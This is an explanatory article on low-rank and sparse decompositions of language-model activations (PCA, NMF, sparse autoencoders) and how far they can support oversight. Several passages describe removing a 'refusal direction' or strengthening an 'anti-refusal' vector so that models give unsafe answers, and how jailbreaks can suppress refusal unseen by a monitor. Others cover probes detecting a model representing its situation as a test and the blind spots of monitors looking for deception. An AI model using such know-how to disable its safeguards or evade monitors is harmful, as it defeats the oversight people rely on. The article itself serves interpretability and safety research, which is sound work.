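# Low-rank and sparse concept decompositions of neural network activations: how faithful they are, and what they omit, when used for oversight

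## Activations, concepts and what "faithful" means

A concept decomposition rewrites the internal state of a neural network as a weighted sum of directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as "French text" or "harmful request". Low-rank methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), use fewer directions than the state has numbers. Sparse methods have a much larger set of directions, called a dictionary, but use only a few of them for any one input. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns the dictionary from data. Both families interest people who oversee AI systems, because a readable internal state would let them look for unsafe behaviour inside the model as well as in its output. How far they can rely on a decomposition depends on the sense in which it is faithful,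 and researchers use "faithful" for at least four different properties.

### Neurons and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of one) or one image patch. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Each entry is the output of one neuron, so we can sometimes read the vector by finding out what each neuron responds to. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

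One harmless explanation is that the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a network stores two concepts along two neuron axes, and someone rotates both concepts by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the concepts are still at right angles and no information is lost. This suggests looking for concepts in directions, which may span many neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". We might also expect this because most of a network's computation is linear, so a later neuron can pick up a concept in a single step if the concept is a direction.

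The other explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so a reading along one direction also includes a little of every other active concept that overlaps with it. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, interference is rare, and the benefit of the extra storage can outweigh it.

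Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When every concept was present on every input, the networks learned to represent the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and some later researchers argue that individual neurons are more readable than the hypothesis suggests.

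### Three concepts in two dimensions

A smaller case shows how the storage works and where it breaks. Let the activation have two entries, and let three concepts, say "French text", "computer code" and "legal wording", point 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0); code = (−1/2, √3/2); legal = (−1/2, −√3/2)

We can estimate a concept's strength by taking the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, then replacing a negative result with zero. An input that contains only French, at strength 1, produces the activation (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the estimates are 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly right. French and code together, each at strength 1, produce (1/2, √3/2). The dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the estimates identify the right two concepts but at half their true strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, their directions cancel and the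 activation is (0, 0). An input with none of them produces the same activation, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, apply the same geometry to red, green and blue. Dark red, which has only a third of full red, lands on the same point as salmon, which has full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two colours may be present at once, every point has exactly one reading, but salmon can't be represented. The decoding therefore depends on the assumption that inputs are sparse. When an input violates that assumption, the decoder returns a wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from the vector alone.

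### The common form

Nearly all the methods can be written in one line:

A ≈ ZD

A is a table of activations with one row per input. Each row of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the weights for rebuilding one activation from those directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast existing concept-extraction methods in this form, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) derives it from the linear representation hypothesis. If activations are sparse sums of directions, finding the concepts means recovering those directions and their weights. All the methods try to make the squared difference between A and ZD small. As Rocchi, Fel and Franchi explain in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D.

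PCA requires the directions in D to be at right angles to one another and lets the weights in Z be positive or negative. NMF requires every number in Z and D to be zero or positive, so directions can add to one another but never cancel. A sparse autoencoder computes Z from A with a small trained network and allows only a few non-zero weights in each row of Z. Its D may have many more rows than an activation has dimensions.

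Each restriction assumes something about concepts, and a decomposition can fit the activations well even if that assumption is wrong. In the three-concept example, PCA with two components reconstructs every activation perfectly. But it cannot give each concept its own component, because PCA components must be perpendicular and two dimensions hold only two perpendicular directions.

### Four meanings of faithfulness

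The plainest meaning is *reconstruction*: the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction, x̄ the mean activation and E an average over inputs. Zero is perfect. A method that always answered with the mean would score 1. Papers often report the complement, "variance explained", which is 1 − FVU. The part left over on a given input, x − x̂, is the residual.

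*Substitution* is a demand on behaviour: the network should do the same thing when the reconstruction takes the place of the original activation. Let L(v) be the network's average prediction error, normally cross-entropy, when the vector v stands at that layer. Then

substitution loss = L(x̂) − L(x)

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the same quantity splice cost. Many papers report a rescaled version, "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with a deliberately destroyed activation:

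loss recovered = (L(destroyed) − L(x̂)) / (L(destroyed) − L(x))

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how the activation is removed for the baseline. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 13.0, the method has recovered 98%. If replacing the activation with its mean gives a loss of 5.0, the same reconstruction has recovered only 90%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes measuring the compute needed to train a language model to the degraded loss, which has the advantage of expressing the damage in terms of model quality.

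*Identification* requires the directions to match concepts that the network uses. A concept can be readable from an activation without the network using it. In a study of chess-playing transformers that Shi and colleagues review, simple classifiers scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing about chess, but castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript. Researchers get better evidence from intervention, in which they remove or strengthen a direction and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected for that concept.

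A decomposition is *complete* if it leaves out nothing important. Coverage measures this as the share of the concepts a network uses that the decomposition represents. Shi and colleagues grade claims about concepts on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Completeness is not one of these levels. It is a claim about the whole set of concepts, so evidence about individual concepts, however much there is, cannot establish it.

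### Why one does not carry over to the next

Reconstruction scores weight every direction by its variance, which is a poor guide to how much the direction matters downstream. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along one dominant direction. The SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. A high-variance direction can also be nearly irrelevant to behaviour. Braun and colleagues, whose result Shi and colleagues report, found that the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional effect after the first token, though an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents to represent it (a latent is one learned entry of a dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given input). An approximation can also miss some of the variance with little effect on the output. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying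 Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approximated the states of small networks that copy or reverse strings of numbers. Their approximation missed about 6% of the variance, but the networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time.

What a residual contains therefore has to be measured, and in at least one well-studied case it was not noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the residual of SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Both parts contributed to the substitution loss, roughly in proportion to their size.

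Good substitution does not establish identification either, and a line of algebra shows why. For any invertible matrix M,

ZD = (ZM)(M⁻¹D)

The right-hand side has different weights and directions but the same product. The rebuilt activations are identical, so FVU and substitution loss are identical too, and neither can be used to choose between the two sets of directions. Only restrictions on Z and D can do that. PCA picks one set by taking the directions in order of variance, a convention that need not be related to the network's concepts. Sparsity rules out most choices of M, but in practice too many remain. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or initialisation lead to very different SAE decompositions with similar reconstruction error.

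Synthetic data show the problem clearly because the true directions are known. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, also reported by Shi and colleagues, the data came from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A third design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the failure is not inevitable. Researchers can't make this check on a real network, because its true directions are unknown.

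A dictionary of genuine concepts may still omit others. In the chess study, researchers could list board properties in advance and check whether some latent tracked each one. The best dictionaries had a coverage score of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights, so they had captured real information about the board. But linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, scored 0.98 on the same properties, so the activations contained much information that the dictionaries missed. Even a perfect score would not have proved a dictionary complete, because the score covers only the properties that people thought to list.

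### What an overseer wants

How much these gaps matter depends on what the decomposition is used for. Detecting a known harm, such as a model processing a request for a weapon, takes only one direction that reliably tracks one concept. Labelled examples can show how often the detection is wrong, and the rest of the dictionary could be worthless without affecting the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a linear probe this way on its model Claude Mythos to detect whether the model represented its situation as a test, and got a positive reading in 8 to 17% of cases. Superposition can cause false alarms, however. Elhage and colleagues warn that an activation can resemble known examples of deception merely because unrelated concepts have overlapping directions.

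A search looks for harms that nobody has named yet. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input, such as "does this text mention dogs?", from tasks where it is an output, such as "which concepts predict that people will click on this headline?". A search is the second kind of task. It needs at least some latents that correspond to real concepts, and a way to check each find. It doesn't need a latent for every concept, because missing some problems doesn't invalidate the real ones it finds.

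Assurance is much more demanding. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and they thought the most promising route was to identify and enumerate every concept in the network. The list would have to be complete, because if no latent for deception becomes active, either the network is not representing deception or the dictionary has no latent for it, and the latents' activations can't distinguish the two cases. The list would also have to stay complete on inputs unlike those used to build it. Even then, it would be only a step towards the guarantee, because a harmful computation could combine individually harmless concepts.

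### The rival views

Researchers disagree about which of these jobs the methods can do largely because they disagree about what the methods recover. One view is that a few dimensions suffice. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40 to 90% of the variability in six language models' activations, which have about 5,000 dimensions. Supporters of large sparse dictionaries argue that a long list of rarely active latents yields units that each correspond to a single concept. Peng and colleagues trace this argument to work by Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton and their co-authors in 2023 and 2024. Others think a direction is the wrong unit. Zhang and McCoy object that a plain sum of concepts cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, and propose that networks bind each piece of content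 to a position or role. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) represents a concept with a small subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries as tools for discovering unknown concepts, even where they do worse than simpler methods on known ones. This defence does not require a dictionary to list everything the network represents.

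## The case for a few dimensions: PCA, SVD and NMF

The low-rank view is that a few directions capture most of what matters in an activation. This is appealing in practice because one person can look through ten directions in an afternoon. A more serious argument is that researchers have repeatedly changed safety-relevant behaviour, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests, by pushing activations along a single direction. This only partly supports the low-rank view, because they mostly found those directions using labelled examples, which PCA and NMF don't use.

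### PCA and SVD, step by step

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. It first subtracts the mean activation x̄ from each of the n activations in the sample, then computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the variance of the activations along v. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are its eigenvalues.

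The analyst keeps the top k components and discards the rest. To rebuild an activation, PCA measures how far it extends along each of the k components and adds up the results:

x̂ = x̄ + Σⱼ [vⱼ · (x − x̄)] vⱼ, for j = 1 to k

The fraction of variance unexplained is then the sum of the discarded variances divided by the sum of all of them.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is another way to compute the principal components. It factorises the centred table of activations into USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal. The columns of V are the principal components, and each diagonal entry of S, squared and divided by n, is the variance along the corresponding component.

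No set of k directions reconstructs activations with a smaller squared error than the k directions PCA finds, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. This is true even when the activations contain no concepts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cites the theorem to explain why it needs a method other than SVD.

### NMF and parts that never cancel

NMF gives up some of that accuracy for directions that can be read as parts. It allows no negative numbers in Z or D, so the activations must be non-negative too. Activations meet this condition after a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero. A language model's main activations include negative values, and the NMF studies below concern image classifiers.

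Finding the best Z and D is NP-hard, so in practice the algorithm holds D fixed and solves for the best non-negative weights Z, then holds Z fixed and solves for the best non-negative directions D, and repeats until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting guess. For a new input, the algorithm keeps D and solves only for the weights.

A small example shows how NMF differs from PCA. Suppose "mouth" adds to the first entry of an activation and "eyes" to the second. An image crop containing only a mouth produces (2, 0), and one containing only eyes produces (0, 2). Their mean is (1, 1), so after centring they become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). PCA needs one component, (1, −1)/√2, to rebuild both perfectly. But that component means "more mouth and less eyes", which is a contrast between the crops and not a part of either. NMF needs two directions and finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), the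 mouth and the eyes. It can't use a mixed direction such as (1, 1), because any weight on it would add eyes to the mouth-only crop, and no other direction could remove them.

NMF succeeds here because each part appears on its own somewhere in the data. Suppose the activations were instead (2, 1) and (1, 2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild them exactly, and so would the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), so we couldn't use reconstruction error to choose between the two pairs.

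### Concepts that people recognise

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared PCA, NMF and clustering on image classifiers in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their clustering method sorts activations into groups and treats each group's centre as a concept. PCA best preserved the classifiers' predictions, with NMF close behind and clustering last.

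They then tested whether people could understand the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw an image with one region highlighted, and five candidate concepts, each shown through example images. The task was to pick the concept that matched the highlighted region, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Participants chose correctly at these rates:

| Classifier and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
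|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday objects | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA clearly in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants had little sense of which concepts they had misunderstood. On ResNet50 with everyday objects, those who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, but reported about the same level of confidence, at 78%.

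Zhang and colleagues give an explanation for the gap similar to the mouth-and-eyes example: they expect only positive values to carry meaning in a network with ReLU activations. The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage, because it showed participants only the images that scored highest on each concept and left out the low end that a PCA component also has.

*CRAFT* built on this work two years later, partly in response to the weakness of heatmaps, which mark the pixels that influenced a decision. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel reports that heatmaps helped users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel and colleagues wanted to show what a classifier had detected as well as where. They took images that the classifier assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, cut them into crops and applied NMF to the crops' activations. For example, a ResNet50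 had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people with shovels.

*CRAFT* also made the factorisation recursive. Late layers tend to merge concepts that earlier layers keep apart, so some directions look incoherent. For such a direction, the method takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and runs NMF again on those crops at an earlier layer. When participants saw a crop that fitted both the original concept and a sub-concept, about three quarters of them thought the sub-concept suited it better. In a second test, they had to find the odd one out among five crops. Sub-concepts raised non-experts' success rate from 61% to 67%. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that rise was small enough to be chance.

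A concept that makes sense to people may still have no effect on the classifier, so *CRAFT* scores importance separately. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation from the altered weights and runs the rest of the network. Repeating this many times shows how much the output Y fluctuates. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

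which is the share of the fluctuation that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is held fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with the others. This is a real improvement on ranking concepts by variance, but it can only rank what the factorisation has kept. Whatever NMF left in the residual is missing from every rebuilt activation and so gets no score.

People who had seen *CRAFT*'s explanations predicted a husky-or-wolf classifier's decisions on new images 1.53 times as accurately as people who had seen none. The best heatmap method reached 1.34. On a harder task with two species of fox, *CRAFT* scored 0.87, meaning its explanations made people's predictions slightly less accurate.

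### One direction for refusal

The best evidence for the low-rank view comes from language models. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one vector controls whether a chat model declines a request. They averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

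Let r̂ be this vector scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction by replacing each activation x with x − (r̂ · x)r̂ at every layer and every token. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

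*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for requests the model lacked the ability or information to answer. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. So one direction can be enough to control refusal even if the model represents refusal with several.

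*Minionese* (2026) reviews two related findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. An overseer who monitored only the refusal direction would miss such a case, but the harmfulness direction might reveal it.

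### Persona spaces

Recent studies have found that a few dimensions can also summarise a model's whole character, which is broader than refusal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". Each model produced 1,200 responses per role, and a second model filtered out those that didn't express the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one vector per role, or two where a model sometimes took on the role fully and sometimes only in part. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance in these vectors.

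The first component was very similar across models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 for every pair. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' default persona, the helpful assistant, was near one extreme of this component and in the middle range of the others. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

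They tested the axis by intervening on it. Prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Activation capping, which pushes an activation back whenever it moves too far from the assistant, cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. With v as the axis at length 1 and τ as the lowest permitted position along it, the rule is

x ← x − v · min(v · x − τ, 0)

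If an activation's component along v is below τ, the cap raises it to τ. Otherwise the activation stays the same, and nothing perpendicular to v changes in either case. The caps had to cover 8 layers in one model and 16 in the other, but they did not lower scores on four tests of ability. The models also drifted away from the assistant end of the axis without a jailbreak, in long conversations that resembled therapy or dwelt on the model's own nature.

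*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) ran PCA on vectors for 385 personality traits and found that two components explained 59% of the variance. One tracked intellectual competence and the other warmth, which closely matches how people in a 1968 psychology study organised trait words. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a list of personas and found different axes. Its top three components separated the personas by how much they constrained behaviour, by cultural identity and by writing style. The studies also used different models, but PCA can only find variation that the researchers' list contains.

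### Directions found with labels

The low dimension of persona space is also partly a result of averaging hundreds of responses per role, which removes most of the variation in subject matter before PCA. In Lu and colleagues' three models, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone repeating the work use the contrast vector instead of the first principal component, because another model's first component might not correspond to the assistant.

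That contrast vector, like the refusal direction, is a supervised direction, meaning it comes from examples people have labeled. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes several ways to compute such a direction. The simplest is the difference in means. Linear and logistic regression instead fit a formula that predicts the label from the activation, and use its coefficients as the direction.

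A more elaborate method is the recursive feature machine (RFM). Beaglehole and colleagues applied it to language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Science* in February 2026. An RFM first fits a flexible function f that predicts the label from an activation. It then computes the gradient of f at every example, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and averages the outer products:

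M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The algorithm uses M to give more weight to the directions that affect the prediction, refits f and repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final M. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the labels also determine which direction represents the concept.

The formula looks like the covariance matrix in PCA, but it uses gradients instead of activations. In PCA, the top eigenvector is the direction in which the activations vary most. Because an RFM uses labels, its top eigenvector is the direction in which the *label* varies most, and the activations may vary little along it.

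According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team searched for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, they would use 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Strengthening the resulting vector made a model explain a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. Strengthening the "anti-refusal" vector made a model give instructions for robbing a bank. The preprint reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

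### Variance is not importance

All this is good evidence that single directions can control important behaviour. It doesn't follow that those directions are among the top few components of PCA. Consider activations with three perpendicular, uncorrelated directions. Two of them encode topics and have variances of 9 and 4. The third encodes intent, is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, and has a variance of 0.05. Rank-2 PCA keeps the two topics, so it preserves

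(9 + 4) / (9 + 4 + 0.05) = 99.6%

of the variance. The FVU is 0.004, which looks excellent. But the reconstruction contains nothing about intent, and a harmful and a harmless request on the same topics become identical.

The network may depend heavily on the part that PCA discarded. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, a variance of 0.05 puts them at about +0.22 and −0.22 along the intent direction. If a later layer multiplies this value by 20 and converts it into a probability of refusal with the standard logistic function, the original network refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. With the PCA reconstruction, the intent value is always zero, so the network refuses 50% of both. Variance measures how large a signal is at one layer, but later weights can amplify a small signal enough to determine the output.

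A similar problem arises with rare concepts, even strong ones. A concept that has strength 10 on one input in 1,000 and is absent from the rest has a variance of only about 0.1. Over a large sample, PCA would rank it far below either topic.

The example assumes that an important concept has low variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that ordinary training can produce such concepts. They trained small networks with two outputs on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, and both were equally important to the task. Yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance.

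They then kept only the top principal components of that layer in one network. With two components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. The network did use the hard feature's signal, since moving activations along its direction flipped the network's answers for that feature without changing the others. This took a smaller push than for the easy feature.

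Keeping four components solves the problem in this network, but only because the researchers knew what to look for. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on a larger number of easy features, the hard feature moved further down the list of components. Features that appeared in 10% of the training data also had less variance than equally difficult ones that appeared in half of it. Both findings are discouraging for oversight if unsafe behaviour tends to involve complex or rare concepts, although no one has shown that it generally does.

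The bias isn't universal. In residual networks trained to classify single objects, shape accounted for the most variance even though it was the hardest feature to learn, and some training settings slightly favoured the hard feature in the small networks too. All the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. The experiments show that variance can be a poor guide to importance, but not how often this happens in the models people want to oversee.

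### What labels cost

Supporters of the low-rank view can reply that supervised directions avoid the problem. In the worked example, someone with labelled requests can subtract the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. If both groups cover the same topics, the topics cancel and only intent remains, however small its variance.

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on random topics, the two groups will typically differ by about 0.42 along the first topic direction by chance. The true difference along the intent direction is 0.45, so the estimated vector would reflect topic almost as much as intent. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic removes this error. Regression can also correct for topic, as long as topic doesn't reliably predict intent in the examples.

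The larger drawback is that someone must name the concept first. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the RFM researchers, told MIT News that searching without labels is like fishing for one species "with a big net", whereas his team uses bait. Labels suit the detection of known harms, but they don't help find unknown ones, because nobody can label misbehaviour they haven't thought of.

The persona studies partly avoid this problem, since Lu and colleagues listed the characters but used PCA to find the axis that separated them. But a single axis can merge characters that behave differently. In their data, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

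## The case for large sparse dictionaries: sparse autoencoders

Supporters of sparse dictionaries aim to give every concept the network represents its own latent, including "angel", "demon", "French text" and "harmful request". Nobody would have to name the concepts beforehand.

The case for large sparse dictionaries builds on superposition. If activations are sparse sums of concept directions, the dictionary that reconstructs them with the fewest latents should consist of those directions, as long as it is wide enough to include them all. Language models represent a great many concepts, so the dictionary may need millions of latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives this reason for training a very large dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4.

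An auditor could search the resulting list of concepts for an entry such as "hiding information from the user", find the inputs that activate it, and suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the list were complete, the absence of such an entry would also be informative.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim less in *Qwen-Scope*, where they call latents a "candidate vocabulary" for describing the information in an activation. In one of their examples, a Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the faulty answer and found a highly active one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English.

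### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE consists of an encoder, which converts an activation x into a list of latent strengths z, and a decoder, which converts the list back into an activation:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Each row of W₁ is a detector for one latent. The encoder takes the row's dot product with the activation (less the offset b), adds a constant from c, and replaces a negative result with zero. Each column of W₂ is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. The offset b has much the same role as the mean activation in PCA. For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a typical dictionary has about 65,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active on any one token.

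Training needs activations but no labels. The language model stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared error measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

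### A weak concept next to a strong one

Consider a dictionary with three latents, for activations with two entries:

harmful request = (1, 0); poetry = (0, 1); chemistry = (0.6, 0.8)

An input with chemistry at strength 2 and a harmful request at strength 0.5 produces

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1.7, 1.6)

The same activation also equals 1.7 of "harmful request" plus 1.6 of "poetry". Both readings use two latents and rebuild the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 2.5 in the correct reading and 3.3 in the other, so the L1 penalty favours the correct one. The supporters' argument relies on the correct reading having the smaller total, as it does here. If the input really were a harmful poem with those strengths, the penalty would still favour the chemistry reading.

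Now suppose the SAE may keep only one latent. The activation's dot products with the three directions are 1.7, 1.6 and 2.3, so the best choice is chemistry at strength 2.3, which gives (1.38, 1.84). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16, only about 3% of the activation's squared length of 5.45. But the weaker concept is missing from the active latents, so an auditor who read them would see an ordinary chemistry question.

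An SAE with no limit on the number of active latents may still drop the weaker one. If the loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, including "harmful request" lowers the squared error by 0.16 but adds λ to the loss, so training favours leaving it out whenever λ is above 0.16, however much the network's later layers depend on it.

### What the variants change

The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each latent, so the SAE can lower its loss by setting every strength too low. This fault is called shrinkage. In the example, with λ at 0.4, the loss is lowest when chemistry has strength 1.875 instead of 2 and the harmful request has 0.375 instead of 0.5. Both lose 0.125, which is a sixteenth of chemistry's original strength but a quarter of the harmful request's.

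TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and train on squared error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Dropping the penalty removes the cause of shrinkage, and setting k lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

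TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest latent activations across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. The drawback is that an input's active latents then depend on the other inputs in the batch. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace selection across the batch with fixed thresholds after training.

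JumpReLU SAEs learn those thresholds from the start. Each latent has its own threshold θ, and values above θ pass through unchanged while lower values become zero. The number of active latents can therefore vary between tokens without any shrinkage. Training penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their strength. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and researchers have to train the thresholds with an approximate one. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the count in the penalty with its squared distance from a target, which keeps the average number of active latents near that target.

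Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is that in a wider dictionary, a broad latent often splits into several narrow ones, and a narrow latent can absorb part of a broad one. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "snake" separately, and both are present whenever a text mentions a snake. An SAE can activate one latent instead of two by including the animal direction in the "snake" latent. The "animal" latent then does not activate on snakes, so its label no longer describes when it is active.

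Matryoshka training uses nested dictionaries to discourage this. The first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. If "animal" is in the smallest group and "snake" is not, "animal" has to be active on snakes, because the smallest group has no other way to represent them. In Gemma Scope 2, the earlier latents were active more often than the later ones. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka training resolves splitting.

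All these designs use squared error to measure reconstruction quality, but McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their dictionaries a little further with a term for how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predictions. That term could keep a dictionary from losing a weak concept that has a large effect on those predictions, at least on the training text.

### From small models to GPT-4

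In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues applied the L1 design to language models. This early work mostly used small dictionaries on small models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the kind of specific, recognisable concept that supporters had hoped to find.

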